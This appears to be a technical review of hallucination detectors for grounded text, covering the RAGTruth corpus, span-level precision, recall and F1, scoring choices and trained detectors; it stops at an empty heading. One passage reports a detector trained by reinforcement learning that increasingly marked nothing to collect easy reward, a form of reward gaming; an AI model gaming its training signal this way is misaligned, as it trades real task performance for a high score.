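# Fine-tuned and training-free hallucination detectors: precision and recall on span-labelled tests of grounded text

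## Hallucinated spans in grounded text and the kinds of detector that look for them

In grounded generation, a large language model writes an answer, summary or description that must rest on supplied source material, such as web pages, a news article or a database record. When a search system picks the material, this is usually called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Models doing this work still write things that the material contradicts or does not contain, and a hallucination detector is a program that looks for them. Some detectors only pass or fail a whole response, while others try to identify the hallucinated words.

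*RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) includes an example of a hallucinated span. A language model was asked how to prepare for an ultrasound and answered from retrieved web passages. According to one passage, the time for a 3D ultrasound is between weeks 20 and 32 of pregnancy, but "the best pictures are between 24 and 30 weeks". The model advised booking the appointment "between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy for the best pictures". Human annotators marked only those eleven words of the sentence as wrong. They did not mark the advice to wait until week 17 to learn the baby's sex, which the passage supports.

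Both numbers and the phrase about the best pictures occur in the passage, but the model attached the wider range to the wrong claim. A detector that only checked whether each number appears somewhere in the source would miss this error.

A marked stretch like this, with a start and an end in the response, is called a span. Span-level detection means judging which words or characters are hallucinated, while response-level detection means judging whether a response contains any hallucination. Some researchers instead judge sentences or tokens (the word pieces in which language models process text).

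### Unsupported is not the same as false

In grounded generation, a hallucination is any part of a response that the supplied source contradicts or does not support, even if it is true. Elsewhere the word often means a statement that is false about the world. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) describes how, as models became more capable, many researchers shifted from asking whether a text keeps to its input to asking whether it is correct. *FaithBench* (2024), a benchmark of summaries, gives the example of a passage in which water has a smell. A response to that passage that calls water odorless is correct but still a hallucination. Agreement with the source is commonly called faithfulness and agreement with the facts is called factuality. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) recommends keeping the two apart.

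*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) argued that unsupported additions to a summary are acceptable if they are true given the document and relevant background knowledge. In *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021) found that much of what summarising systems added was true and could give readers useful background.

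For RAGTruth, Niu and colleagues took the stricter view that a detail missing from the source counts as a hallucination even if it may be true. If a description says a restaurant accepts credit cards but the record has no entry on payment, the annotators mark the claim. They chose this rule because models get such details wrong fairly often, partly because their stored knowledge goes out of date, and because RAG applications usually tell models not to supply them. Spans that may well be true get an extra label, and they make up 1,928 of the corpus's 14,289 spans, or 13.5%. The share is highest in answers to questions, at 29% by the counts in the paper, against about 10% in descriptions of businesses and 8% in news summaries. A detector that looks only for false statements will therefore miss many of the spans marked in the answers.

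### The RAGTruth corpus

RAGTruth holds 17,790 responses, which Niu and colleagues collected by giving 2,965 inputs to each of six models from 2023: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, three sizes of Meta's Llama 2, and Mistral 7B. The three tasks are answering a question about daily life from three web passages, describing a restaurant or nightlife venue from its Yelp record (structured fields such as parking, Wi-Fi and reservations) and up to three customer reviews, and summarising a news article.

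The prompts for the first two tasks told the models to keep to the source, and the prompt for questions supplied a sentence to use when the passages held no answer, so the models made these errors without being asked to. Makers of other test sets sometimes plant errors or ask a model to hallucinate. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) found such errors easier to detect than natural ones.

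Two annotators with degrees in English, communications or a related field marked each response independently, and a third review followed where they differed considerably (they agreed less often on spans than on whole responses). They also sorted every span into one of four types:

- Evident conflict is a plain contradiction. In one source, most of a group of injured people reached Kathmandu by road; in the response, a team airlifted them.
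- Subtle conflict shifts the meaning. A legal bar on "disparaging" trademarks becomes a bar on "disqualified" ones.
- Evident baseless information is a made-up detail, such as a divorced couple who "later reconciled".
- Subtle baseless information is an inference or embellishment that goes a little beyond the source. A recipe calls for onions, and the response has cooked onions.

Baseless information is much more common than conflict with the source, especially in answers to questions. Detectors therefore mostly have to establish that nothing in the source supports a phrase, which requires searching all of it, whereas they can identify a contradiction by finding one conflicting sentence.

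Hallucination rates depend heavily on whether you count words or responses. In *SHAM-Bench*, which pools RAGTruth with other span-labelled datasets, Huang and Lane (2026) computed the share of hallucinated words in RAGTruth's 2,700 test responses. The table shows those figures beside the response-level counts that Niu and colleagues give for the whole corpus.

| Task | Responses | Responses with at least one marked span | Average share of hallucinated words per response (test set) |
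|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 5,934 | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Business descriptions | 6,198 | 68.6% | 4.0% |
| News summaries | 5,658 | 29.8% | 3.0% |

More than two thirds of the business descriptions contain an error, but about 96% of the words in an average description are correct. Errors are therefore much more common among the whole responses that a response-level detector classifies than among the words that a span-level detector checks.

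Hallucination rates depend as much on the generating model as on the task. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), which counts a response as hallucinated if it has at least one marked span, reports question-answering rates from 4.4% for GPT-4 to 51.2% for the smallest Llama 2. GPT-4 did far worse on business descriptions, where 290 of its 1,033 responses had a marked span. But 209 of its 354 spans on that task come from one labelling convention. When a field in the record was empty, models often wrote that the business lacked the feature, and Niu and colleagues counted this as baseless because an empty field means "unknown". GPT-4 would do much better on this task if an empty field were read as "no".

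RAGTruth is still the reference corpus largely because it has few competitors. *CORTEX* (2026) describes it as the only public RAG benchmark whose human-marked spans are fine enough for token-level tests, and Huang and Lane know of just one other benchmark with human span labels that covers several tasks. However, RAGTruth is dated, as its six models are several generations behind current ones. *LUMINA* (2025) uses an extended test set with responses from Llama 3 8B, but this updates the corpus by only about a year.

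### Sorting the detectors

Published taxonomies mostly sort detectors by how much access they need to the generator, the model that wrote the text. In *OpenHalDet*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) divide sixteen methods into black-box, gray-box and white-box groups. Black-box methods use only the text, gray-box methods also use the probabilities that the generator gave to its words, and white-box methods use its hidden states (the lists of numbers that pass between its layers) or its attention (the weights that govern how much each token draws on earlier ones). This scheme is sensible for engineers, but it can group methods that need training with methods that don't. For example, *RAGognizer* (2026) lists fine-tuned evaluator models, which learn from examples, as black-box methods alongside repeated-sampling checks, which need no training.

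Two questions separate the kinds better. Does the detector learn from hallucination labels? And what does it read?

| What it reads | Learns from hallucination labels | Learns nothing from them |
|---|---|---|
| The source and the response, as text | Trained detector | Prompted judge |
| A language model's internals | Probe | Training-free detector (token probabilities, attention, hidden states) |
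| Repeated samples of the output | – | Training-free detector (agreement between samples) |

A trained detector is a separate model fine-tuned on labelled hallucinations, such as the Llama 2 13B that Niu and colleagues trained on RAGTruth. A prompted judge is a general language model that is given the source and the response and instructed to list the unsupported content, without fine-tuning for the task. A probe is a small classifier that also learns from labels, but its input is the internal activity of a language model. A training-free detector doesn't learn from labels, and scores a response using either the model's internals, such as low probabilities for its own words, or repeated samples. SelfCheckGPT, for example, draws further responses from the same model and checks whether they support the first.

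A few methods don't fit neatly into either the fine-tuned or the training-free group. Semantic entropy probes are trained, but they learn to predict how much a model's repeated answers differ in meaning, which nobody has to label. Training-free detectors can still need tuning. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, a study of detectors and the benchmarks behind their scores, point out that uncertainty scores typically need a calibrated threshold, the score above which the detector flags text as hallucinated. Choosing that threshold well takes data.

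### What each kind needs

Trained detectors and prompted judges need only the source and the response to check for hallucinations, so they work on the output of any generator, including closed ones. But training a detector first requires labelled data, which costs money to produce. Two paid annotators reviewed each of RAGTruth's 15,090 training responses. Probes can work with a smaller labelled set, according to Belikova and Rykov, and prompted judges may need none.

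Repeated sampling requires access to the generator, the original prompt and the source, so it cannot be used on a finished text of unknown origin. Niu and colleagues drew three extra responses for every response they tested with SelfCheckGPT. Li and colleagues drew five, and found that sampling methods consistently took more computation than methods that reuse signals from a single response.

Token probabilities used to be easy to get because commercial services returned them with the text, but some newer models don't provide them. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user called J_Kvt asked why the probabilities had disappeared and was told that the 3.X models no longer return them, by design. Microsoft also lists them as unsupported for reasoning models on its Azure service. A method that relies on token probabilities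 and ran on closed models in 2023 may therefore not work on their successors.

Hidden states and attention are harder still to obtain. *Low-Cost Black-Box Detection of LLM Hallucinations via Dynamical System Prediction* (2026) notes that methods of this type are typically feasible only when the model runs locally. Two of RAGTruth's six generators are closed OpenAI models, so outsiders cannot read the generator's own internals for a third of the corpus. They can instead feed the source and response through a separate open model and read that model's internals. Belikova and Rykov accept this for some methods but want researchers to report it openly, since the detector then measures how a second model processes the text, not what happened inside the model that wrote it.

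### Precision, recall and F1

Precision is the share of the text flagged by a detector that annotators labelled as hallucinated. Recall is the share of the labelled text that the detector flags. In the ultrasound answer, annotators marked eleven words. Suppose a detector flags the eight words "schedule the appointment between 20 and 32 weeks". Five of the eight lie inside the marked span, so precision is 5/8, or 62.5%. The detector found five of the eleven marked words, so recall is 5/11, or about 45%.

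F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is twice their product divided by their sum. Here it is about 53%. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so high recall alone does not give a detector a good F1, at least when hallucinations are rare. At the response level, the same eight-word flag counts as a complete success because the response contains a hallucination and the detector flagged it.

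An F1 score is hard to interpret without knowing the level at which it was measured and the prevalence at that level, meaning the share of items that annotators labelled as hallucinated. A detector that flags everything has a recall of 100% and a precision equal to the prevalence. On RAGTruth's business descriptions, such a detector would reach an F1 of 81% at the response level, where prevalence is 68.6%, but only about 8% at the word level, where prevalence is about 4%.

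### What the mistakes cost

*Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) describes a trade-off between missed hallucinations, which leave readers trusting claims the source does not support, and false alarms, which can suppress correct answers. People do not seem to weigh these errors equally. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed eight chatbot users mock-ups of a medical conversation with confidence labels. Participants generally found a low-confidence label on a correct answer confusing but acceptable. They considered a high-confidence label on a wrong answer a serious problem, and one said it would probably end their use of AI. This evidence is limited because the sample was small and participants were reacting to imagined cases.

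Span marks are meant to let readers check the doubtful phrases and skip the rest, but *SpanUQ* (2026) warns that readers may assume the unmarked text has been verified. If they do, a detector with low recall is worse than none, because readers are less alert to the errors it misses. Marks can also make readers too distrustful. Warren and colleagues cite an experiment in which highlighting uncertain passages reduced overreliance but also made people more likely to reject correct responses.

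False alarms do more harm when a system acts on them automatically. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, had one model answer cardiology questions from memory and a second, prompted model check each claim against the guidelines. A manual audit confirmed 284 of the 606 flagged claims as true hallucinations, a claim-level precision of 47%. The system then rewrote what it had flagged, and this rewriting introduced 35% of the genuine errors left in the final answers. The system was still worth running because hallucinated content fell by roughly a factor of ten overall.

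Low precision matters less when a second check takes little effort. *MAM-AI* (2026), which describes a medical RAG system for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, evaluated the system's answers with Lynx, a fine-tuned detector. Lynx caught almost everything, but its response-level precision was only 0.36 to 0.57, partly because it also flagged refusals and incomplete answers. GPT-5 then reviewed every flag, and the evaluation counted only the contradictions and unsupported additions that it confirmed.

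## How precision and recall are computed on spans, and how the choice of measure changes the ranking

To score a detector on spans, researchers usually treat a span as a set of character positions in the response. One set holds every position that the detector flagged, and another holds every position that the annotators marked. Then:

Precision = |predicted ∩ labelled| / |predicted|

Recall = |predicted ∩ labelled| / |labelled|

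The vertical bars count the characters in a set, and ∩ means the characters that two sets share. F1 is twice the number of shared characters, divided by the number of predicted characters plus the number of labelled characters. Niu and colleagues scored RAGTruth by character overlap. Su, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Hallucination Span Detection*, and Dong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *SOPO*, use these formulas for detectors they trained on RAGTruth.

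The score depends on whether words, characters or tokens are counted. The imagined detector in the ultrasound example had an F1 of about 53% when counting words. When counting characters, the detector flagged 48 and the annotators marked 58, with 23 in both. Precision falls to 48%, recall to 40% and F1 to 43%, because the detector's mistakes happen to be in longer words than its hits. Huang and Lane count tokens, and treat a whole token as flagged if any part of it overlaps a span.

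Character counts also weight each error by its length. A wrong year is four characters long and an invented sentence may be 150, so a detector can miss many wrong numbers and still score well. Dong and colleagues warn of another problem with errors only a few words long, where a boundary off by one token can cut F1 from 1.0 to 0.2.

### From token scores to spans, and from spans to a verdict

Many detectors score each token in the response, and these scores have to be converted into spans. *LettuceDetect* (Kovács and Recski, 2025) trains a detector to estimate the probability that each token is hallucinated, flags every token above 0.5, and joins neighbouring flagged tokens into one span. Detectors built on generative models skip this step because they write out the hallucinated phrases as text. Su and colleagues search the response for each phrase to find where it starts and ends.

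Raw token scores are noisy, so thresholding them can flag isolated words in a correct sentence. *CORTEX* smooths the scores first, assuming that neighbouring tokens have the same label with a probability of 0.993. Suppose that one token scores 0.9 in the middle of a long run of tokens that score 0.1. If only that token were hallucinated, the label would have to change twice, and each change has a probability of 0.007. Smoothing therefore lowers the token's score to below 0.001. A run of several high scores survives smoothing because it requires the same two changes but provides much more evidence for them.

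At the response level, a response usually counts as hallucinated if the detector flags anything in it. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) applies this rule to its language-model judges. *CORTEX* uses the highest token score as the score of the whole response. In both cases, a single token can determine how the whole response is classified. If a detector wrongly flagged one clean token in a thousand, independently, it would flag 14% of clean 150-token responses. Real false alarms tend to cluster, which lowers that figure, but a longer response still gives the detector more chances to raise one.

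Response-level scoring does not measure where in a response the detector's flags fall, so detectors can rank differently on response-level and span-level F1. Dong and colleagues trained the same 4-billion-parameter model in several ways. After ordinary supervised fine-tuning, it had a response-level F1 of 84.7% and a span-level F1 of 58.7%. A version trained with a standard form of reinforcement learning scored slightly lower on whole responses, at 84.0%, but higher on spans, at 60.2%.

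### Pooled F1 and per-response average F1

Two measures use the formulas above to combine many responses into one score. Pooled F1 adds up the character counts of all responses and applies the formulas once. Per-response average F1 applies the formulas to each response and takes the mean. The average needs a special rule for clean responses, which have no labelled spans to overlap with. Each scores 1 if the detector marks nothing and 0 if it marks anything.

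Suppose ten responses have 1,000 characters each, and two of them each contain one 100-character error. Detector A marks nothing. Detector B marks both errors exactly, but also marks 100 characters in each of four clean responses.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Characters flagged | 0 | 600 |
| Flagged characters that are hallucinated | 0 | 200 |
| Pooled precision | undefined | 33% |
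| Pooled recall | 0% | 100% |
| **Pooled F1** | **0%** | **50%** |
| **Per-response average F1** | **80%** | **60%** |

Detector A gets full marks for the eight clean responses and nothing for the other two. Detector B gets full marks for the two hallucinated responses and for the four clean ones it left alone. Averaging therefore ranks A, which flags nothing, above B, which finds every error. Pooling gives no credit for leaving a clean response unflagged, and counts only the characters that B wrongly flagged in the clean responses.

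Su and colleagues trained a detector by reinforcement learning and evaluated it with pooled F1, but the training reward was F1 on one response at a time, with a reward of 1 for leaving a clean response unmarked. The model could easily earn the full reward on a clean response by returning an empty list, while on a hallucinated response it had to match the span boundaries exactly. As training went on, it increasingly marked nothing, so precision stayed high while recall fell. Halving the weight of clean responses in the training updates recovered some of the recall.

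### The same detectors under two measures

Niu and colleagues' fine-tuned Llama 2 13B and the large version of LettuceDetect both have published pooled and averaged scores. The pooled scores come from Niu and colleagues and from Kovács and Recski, and the averages come from Huang and Lane's SHAM-Bench. The rows for a detector that marks nothing are calculated from the number of clean responses.

| Span-level F1 on RAGTruth (%) | Question answering | Business descriptions | News summaries |
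|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled: Llama 2 13B | 58.2 | 53.5 | 38.8 |
| Pooled: LettuceDetect-large | 64.4 | 60.0 | 44.6 |
| Pooled: marking nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average: Llama 2 13B | 86.5 | 65.4 | 83.5 |
| Average: LettuceDetect-large | 83.3 | 61.4 | 69.5 |
| Average: marking nothing | 82 | 36 | 77 |

(Kovács and Recski reprint the Llama detector's summary score as 38.6, but its precision and recall give 38.8.)

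Huang and Lane call their scores averages but do not say how they score clean responses, meaning those with no labelled span. Their other results make the rule fairly clear. They report that Qwen3-4B, a small prompted model, averages a span F1 of 0.13 on clean responses, and 0.67 when it reasons before answering. Pooled F1 would always be zero or undefined on these responses, because they contain no labelled characters to find. The reported values make sense only as averages in which a clean response scores 1 when the model marks nothing. On that reading, the model marked nothing in 13% of clean responses without reasoning, and in 67% with it.

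Under this measure, a program that marks nothing scores the percentage of responses that are clean. RAGTruth's test set has 900 responses per task. Kovács and Recski's recall figures fit 160 hallucinated answers, 579 hallucinated business descriptions and 204 hallucinated summaries. These add up to 943, which is also the total in Mulakkayala and colleagues' counts. So about 82% of the answers and 77% of the summaries are clean. LettuceDetect-large scores lower on summaries than a program that marks nothing, and the Llama detector's 86.5% on answers is only about four points higher than that program's score.

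Averaging accounts for most of the jump in scores between the two halves of the table, but it is only part of the reason the two detectors swap places. By Niu and colleagues' response-level figures, their detector wrongly flagged about 63 clean summaries and missed about 92 hallucinated ones. Each of these summaries scores 0, so even with perfect spans everywhere else the detector's average could not exceed 82.8%, yet Huang and Lane report 83.5%. For LettuceDetect-large, the original response-level figures imply an average of at least 70.2% on summaries, but Huang and Lane report 69.5%. The detectors must have produced somewhat different output in the two evaluations, perhaps because of a different prompt or version.

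Changing only how the task scores are combined can also change the ranking. Su and colleagues averaged the scores from the three tasks, which gave their 14-billion-parameter detector 58.3%. The same calculation gives LettuceDetect-large 56.4%. Dong and colleagues objected that the standard on RAGTruth is to pool the counts from all three tasks. They reconstructed the pooled scores from the published precision and recall, adjusting for Su and colleagues having tested on 875 answers instead of 900. The 14-billion-parameter detector stayed at 58.3%, but LettuceDetect-large rose to 58.9%, which put it ahead.

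This is because LettuceDetect-large is weak on summaries, which contain only about a fifth of the hallucinated words in the test set. Summaries count for a third of a task average but much less of a pooled score. A lead of 0.6 points means little anyway, because when Dong and colleagues compared detectors on these 2,700 responses, the 95% confidence intervals for differences in span F1 extended about two points or more on either side.

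Some benchmarks use intersection over union (IoU) instead of F1. IoU is the number of characters in both the predicted and labelled spans divided by the number in at least one of them, which for the ultrasound answer is 23/83, or 28%. For any one set of counts, F1 = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so a higher IoU always means a higher F1. Huang and Lane therefore expect the two measures to rank detectors similarly. The rankings are guaranteed to match when counts are pooled across responses, but not when scores are averaged over responses. For example, if one detector has F1 scores of 100% and 0% on two hallucinated responses and another has 60% on both, the second has a higher average F1 (60% against 50%) but a lower average IoU (43% against 50%), because IoU penalises partial overlap more heavily.

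### How prevalence sets the precision

The same detector can have excellent precision on one task and poor precision on another without behaving any differently. Let p be the prevalence, r the recall, and f the false-alarm rate, meaning the share of clean items that the detector flags. Out of N items, pN are hallucinated and the detector flags rpN of them. The other (1 − p)N are clean and it flags f(1 − p)N of those. Precision is the share of all these flags that are right, and N cancels:

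P = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

The table applies this to a detector that finds 80% of hallucinated items and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. The last column gives the F1 of a detector that flags everything, for which r and f are both 1.

| RAGTruth test items | Prevalence | Precision | F1 | F1 from flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business descriptions (whole responses) | 64.3% | 94% | 86% | 78% |
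| News summaries (whole responses) | 22.7% | 70% | 75% | 37% |
| Answers to questions (whole responses) | 17.8% | 63% | 71% | 30% |
| Words, all tasks | about 4% | 25% | 38% | 8% |

At the word level, three out of four flags are wrong even though the detector flags only 10% of clean words. To reach 50% precision with the same recall, it would have to cut that false-alarm rate to about 3%.

Word-level prevalence depends on how it is averaged. Huang and Lane's figures of 3 to 4% are means of the share of hallucinated words in each response. Pooling the words, by dividing the average number of hallucinated words by the average response length, raises the figure for answers to questions from 4.1% to 5.4% and barely changes it for the other two tasks. The pooled prevalence is the right one for a pooled score. At that prevalence, flagging every word gives an F1 of about 6% on summaries, 8% on business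 descriptions and 10% on answers.

Some published results are no better than flagging every response. Niu and colleagues report that GPT-4-turbo, prompted to find hallucinations, had a recall of 100% and a precision of 64.3% on business descriptions, for a response-level F1 of 78.3%. That precision equals the share of descriptions that contain hallucinations, so the model flagged all 900. GPT-3.5-turbo had an F1 of 30.8% on answers, 77.4% on business descriptions and 37.1% on summaries, each within a point of the F1 from flagging everything. LMvLM, a method in which two language models cross-examine each other, had an F1 of 49.4% over the whole test set, where flagging everything gives 51.8%.

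GPT-4-turbo has a pooled span-level F1 of 28.3% and an F1 of 78.3% on whole business descriptions. The span-level score is better evidence that the model can tell hallucinated text from clean text, because flagging every word would score only about 8%.

### AUROC and the precision-recall curve

Precision, recall and F1 describe a detector at one threshold. Other measures, such as AUROC, cover all thresholds. To compute AUROC, you lower the threshold step by step, plot recall against the false-alarm rate, and measure the area under the curve. The area equals the chance that a random hallucinated item scores above a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

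Recall is the share of hallucinated items that a detector flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of clean items it flags. Neither depends on how common hallucinations are, so AUROC, which is computed from these two rates, doesn't either. This makes AUROC useful for comparing tests with different hallucination rates, but it can be high even when precision is poor.

If 40 of 1,000 words are hallucinated, a detector might give its highest scores to 96 clean words, followed by all 40 hallucinated words and then the other 864 clean ones. Each hallucinated word outranks 90% of the clean words, so AUROC is 0.90. But the first 96 words the detector flags are all false alarms, and its highest precision at any threshold is about 29%.

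Mulakkayala and colleagues found a milder version of this on real data. They took the 916 RAGTruth test responses their trained detector had flagged, split them into single claims, and had a prompted model estimate the probability that the source supports each claim. Of the 6,921 claims they could match to the human marks, 1,206 overlapped a marked span. AUROC was 0.881, but flagging every claim with a support probability below 50% gave a claim-level precision of only 40.1%, at a recall of 85.8%. The system wrongly flagged 1,549 of the 5,715 clean claims, or 27%. If half of the claims had been hallucinated, the same recall and false-alarm rate would have given a precision of 76%, with the same AUROC.

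The area under the precision-recall curve is more informative than AUROC when hallucinations are rare. It plots precision against recall across all thresholds, so clean items that rank too high lower it directly. Researchers often calculate it as average precision, which is the mean of the precision values at each hallucinated item in the ranked list. Random guessing scores about the prevalence of hallucinations, rather than the 0.5 it scores on AUROC. The imagined detector with an AUROC of 0.90 has an average precision of about 0.17, against 0.04 for guessing. *CORTEX* reports both measures for tokens.

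Both area measures need a score for every item, and many detectors don't produce one. Prompted judges and fine-tuned generative models usually only list the phrases they label as unsupported. Huang and Lane chose F1 for SHAM-Bench partly for this reason. Comparisons by AUROC tend to leave these detectors out, while comparisons by F1 require choosing a threshold for the detectors that do produce scores.

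### Choosing a threshold on the test set

If researchers try many thresholds on the test responses and report the best F1, the result is biased upwards. Part of the gain may be real, since some thresholds suit a task better than others. But every F1 score is an estimate from a limited sample, and the highest of many estimates is likely to be too high by chance. Researchers can avoid this bias by choosing the threshold on separate labelled responses and keeping it fixed during the test.

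Mulakkayala and colleagues fixed their threshold at 0.50 before computing the results, and also published results for other thresholds. Claim-level F1 was 54.6% at 0.50. At 0.10, where the system flags only claims with less than a 10% probability of support, F1 was 58.5%, with a precision of 46.4% and a recall of 78.9%. Using 0.10 for the main result would have raised the reported F1 by almost four points without any change to the model. They tested no threshold below 0.10, so a lower one might have raised F1 further.

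Picking the best of several training runs causes the same kind of bias. Mulakkayala and colleagues trained their 13-billion-parameter detector five times with different random seeds. One run failed, and the other four had response-level F1 scores of 77.5% to 79.6%, with a mean of 78.75%. They used the best run to select the responses for their claim experiment. They warn that a more typical run would have selected a different and probably noisier set.

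This bias is a particular risk for training-free detectors. A classifier trained to output a probability has an obvious default threshold of 0.5, even if it isn't the best choice, but a measure such as the average log-probability of a sentence has no natural threshold. If researchers set one using the test responses, the detector's F1 reflects a threshold fitted to the test labels, an advantage that a trained detector with a fixed threshold doesn't have.

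## How detectors trained on labelled spans work, and their scores on the data they were trained for

Trained detectors learn from labelled spans how to recognise text that the source does not support, and how readily to flag it. The two main designs both take the source material and the response as input. A generative detector writes out the unsupported phrases, while a token classifier gives each token of the response a probability of being hallucinated.

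### Writing out the unsupported phrases

Niu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 13B, an open model with 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), as a generative detector. In each training example, the input is an instruction, a source and a response, and the target output is the text of the spans that annotators marked in that response.

One RAGTruth answer about quartiles contains the error "highest 75%". According to the source passage, the third quartile splits off the lowest 75% of the data, or the highest 25%. Annotators marked those two words, so the detector must learn to output exactly that span. For a response with no marked errors, it must return an empty list.

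The model learns this as it learned to write in the first place, by predicting the next token. At each position in the target text it assigns a probability to every possible token, and the loss is

L = −Σ log P(target token | input, earlier target tokens)

Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss, which makes the correct list more probable. Niu and colleagues updated all of the parameters in a single pass through the training responses.

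The finished detector outputs phrases without positions or scores. A user has to search the response to locate each phrase, which fails if the model miscopied it and can match the wrong place if a short phrase occurs twice. Without scores, the user also cannot set a threshold to trade precision for recall.

### Giving every token a probability

LettuceDetect is built on ModernBERT, an encoder, which is a language model that reads its whole input at once and represents each token using the text on both sides of it. Kovács and Recski trained it as follows:

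1. They joined the source, the question and the answer into one sequence of up to 4,096 tokens. The longest example in RAGTruth has 2,632 tokens and the median has 741. Older encoders, which stop at 512 tokens, would have cut off more than half of the examples.
2. They labelled each answer token 1 if it lay in a marked span and 0 if it did not. The source and question tokens got no label and did not count towards the loss. The model reads them only as evidence about the answer.
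3. They trained the model for six passes through the data and kept the version with the best token-level F1.

The usual loss for such a classifier, called cross-entropy, is

L = −Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

Here y is a token's label, p is the model's probability that the token is hallucinated, and the sum runs over answer tokens. A token adds a large loss if it is hallucinated and p is near 0, or if it is clean and p is near 1. In the quartile answer, the tokens of "highest 75%" should get high probabilities even though the source contains both "highest" and "75%". The model can only do this by using the fact that the source pairs them differently. After training, the detector flags tokens with p above 0.5 and joins neighbouring flagged tokens into spans.

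The large version has 396 million parameters, about a thirtieth of the Llama detector's size, and the base version has 150 million. Kovács and Recski report speeds of 30 to 60 examples per second on one GPU.

### Precision and recall on RAGTruth

Each cell below gives precision, then recall, on the 2,700 test responses. The span-level figures are percentages of characters, pooled across responses.

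| Span level | Answers | Business descriptions | News summaries | All tasks | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 55.8 / 60.8 | 56.5 / 50.7 | 52.4 / 30.8 | 55.6 / 50.2 | 52.7 |
| LettuceDetect-base | 62.7 / 60.4 | 58.2 / 56.6 | 53.0 / 28.1 | 59.4 / 52.0 | 55.4 |
| LettuceDetect-large | 66.9 / 62.1 | 64.7 / 56.0 | 60.2 / 35.5 | 64.9 / 54.0 | 58.9 |

On RAGTruth, LettuceDetect-large misses almost half of the text that annotators marked as hallucinated, and over a third of the text it flags lies outside their marks. Its scores are still much better than any prompted judge had reached on the corpus when Niu and colleagues published it.

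LettuceDetect-large scores six points higher in F1 than the Llama detector, mainly because its precision is higher. One possible reason is that training corrects a token classifier separately on each token in the answer, whereas a generative detector is trained only to copy a short list of spans. But Niu and colleagues did not publish their code for scoring spans, so Kovács and Recski wrote their own and compared the results with the published figures. Small differences in how the two programs treat span boundaries could explain some of the gap.

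The third entry at the response level is the detector from *RAG-HAT* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a version of Llama 3 8B that checks a response sentence by sentence and outputs an explanation of its verdicts.

| Response level | Answers | Business descriptions | News summaries | All tasks | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 61.6 / 76.3 | 85.4 / 91.0 | 64.0 / 54.9 | 76.9 / 80.7 | 78.7 |
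| LettuceDetect-large | 65.9 / 75.0 | 90.5 / 86.7 | 64.0 / 55.9 | 80.4 / 78.1 | 79.2 |
| RAG-HAT | 76.5 / 73.1 | 92.9 / 90.3 | 77.7 / 59.8 | 87.3 / 80.8 | 83.9 |

RAG-HAT's improvement over the Llama detector comes from fewer false alarms, since their recall is nearly the same. Each finds about 760 of the 943 hallucinated responses, but by these percentages the Llama detector wrongly flags about 230 clean responses and RAG-HAT about 110. Song and colleagues did not test RAG-HAT at the span level.

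Kovács and Recski attribute the *RAG-HAT* detector's high precision to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse outputs. The poster for *RAG-HAT* instead describes DPO as a later stage that trains the generator to hallucinate less. If so, the detector's precision must come from something else, perhaps the newer base model or the practice of explaining each verdict.

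Training labels seem to matter more than architecture. Luna, an earlier token classifier, has a design similar to LettuceDetect's, but its developers trained it on GPT-4's labels for a different collection of answers. On RAGTruth, it has a response-level recall of 86.1% but a precision of only 52.7%. Luna also uses an older encoder, which may explain some of the difference between the two detectors.

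### Where recall stays low

Niu and colleagues measured span-level recall separately for their four types of error. They could not do the same for precision because the detectors don't label errors by type, so a false alarm can't be assigned to one. Detectors found evident errors more easily than subtle ones, both for conflicts with the source and for baseless additions. Unlike an invented detail, a subtle addition usually has a counterpart in the source, so the detector has to learn how much paraphrase or inference annotators allow before marking an error.

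Detection also varies widely between tasks. All three detectors in the second table completely miss at least 40% of the hallucinated summaries. If the summaries that LettuceDetect-large misses contain as much marked text as the ones it flags, they account for about two thirds of the hallucinated characters it misses on this task. That is probably an overestimate, since a summary with little marked text is easier to miss. On business descriptions, by contrast, LettuceDetect-large flags 87% of the hallucinated descriptions but only 56% of the hallucinated characters, so most of the characters it misses are in descriptions it flagged.

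Two differences may explain why hallucinations are harder to detect in summaries than in answers. The CNN and Daily Mail articles behind most of the summaries average 648 words, against 243 for the passages behind an answer, so there is more text to search. Hallucinated summaries also have only about 1.2 marked spans each, compared with 1.7 for hallucinated answers and 2.2 for hallucinated business descriptions, so a detector that misses one span usually misses the hallucinated summary altogether. A shortage of training examples does not explain the difference, since by Su and colleagues' counts RAGTruth has 1,480 hallucinated summaries and 1,546 hallucinated answers for training and validation.

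Dong and colleagues broke down their own detectors' results and found support for both explanations. F1 generally fell as the source got longer, though not steadily. Responses with exactly one marked span were among the most persistently difficult, which Dong and colleagues attribute to false alarms in the accurate text around the error.

They also looked at the responses with the shortest spans. Their most elaborate training method helped little where the error was a single wrong number or date, but it raised F1 from 0.31 to 0.56 on slightly longer phrases that contained a logical slip. That second group covers only half a percent of the examples, or about 14 responses at most, so a few lucky cases could explain the gain.

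### How training sets the balance between misses and false alarms

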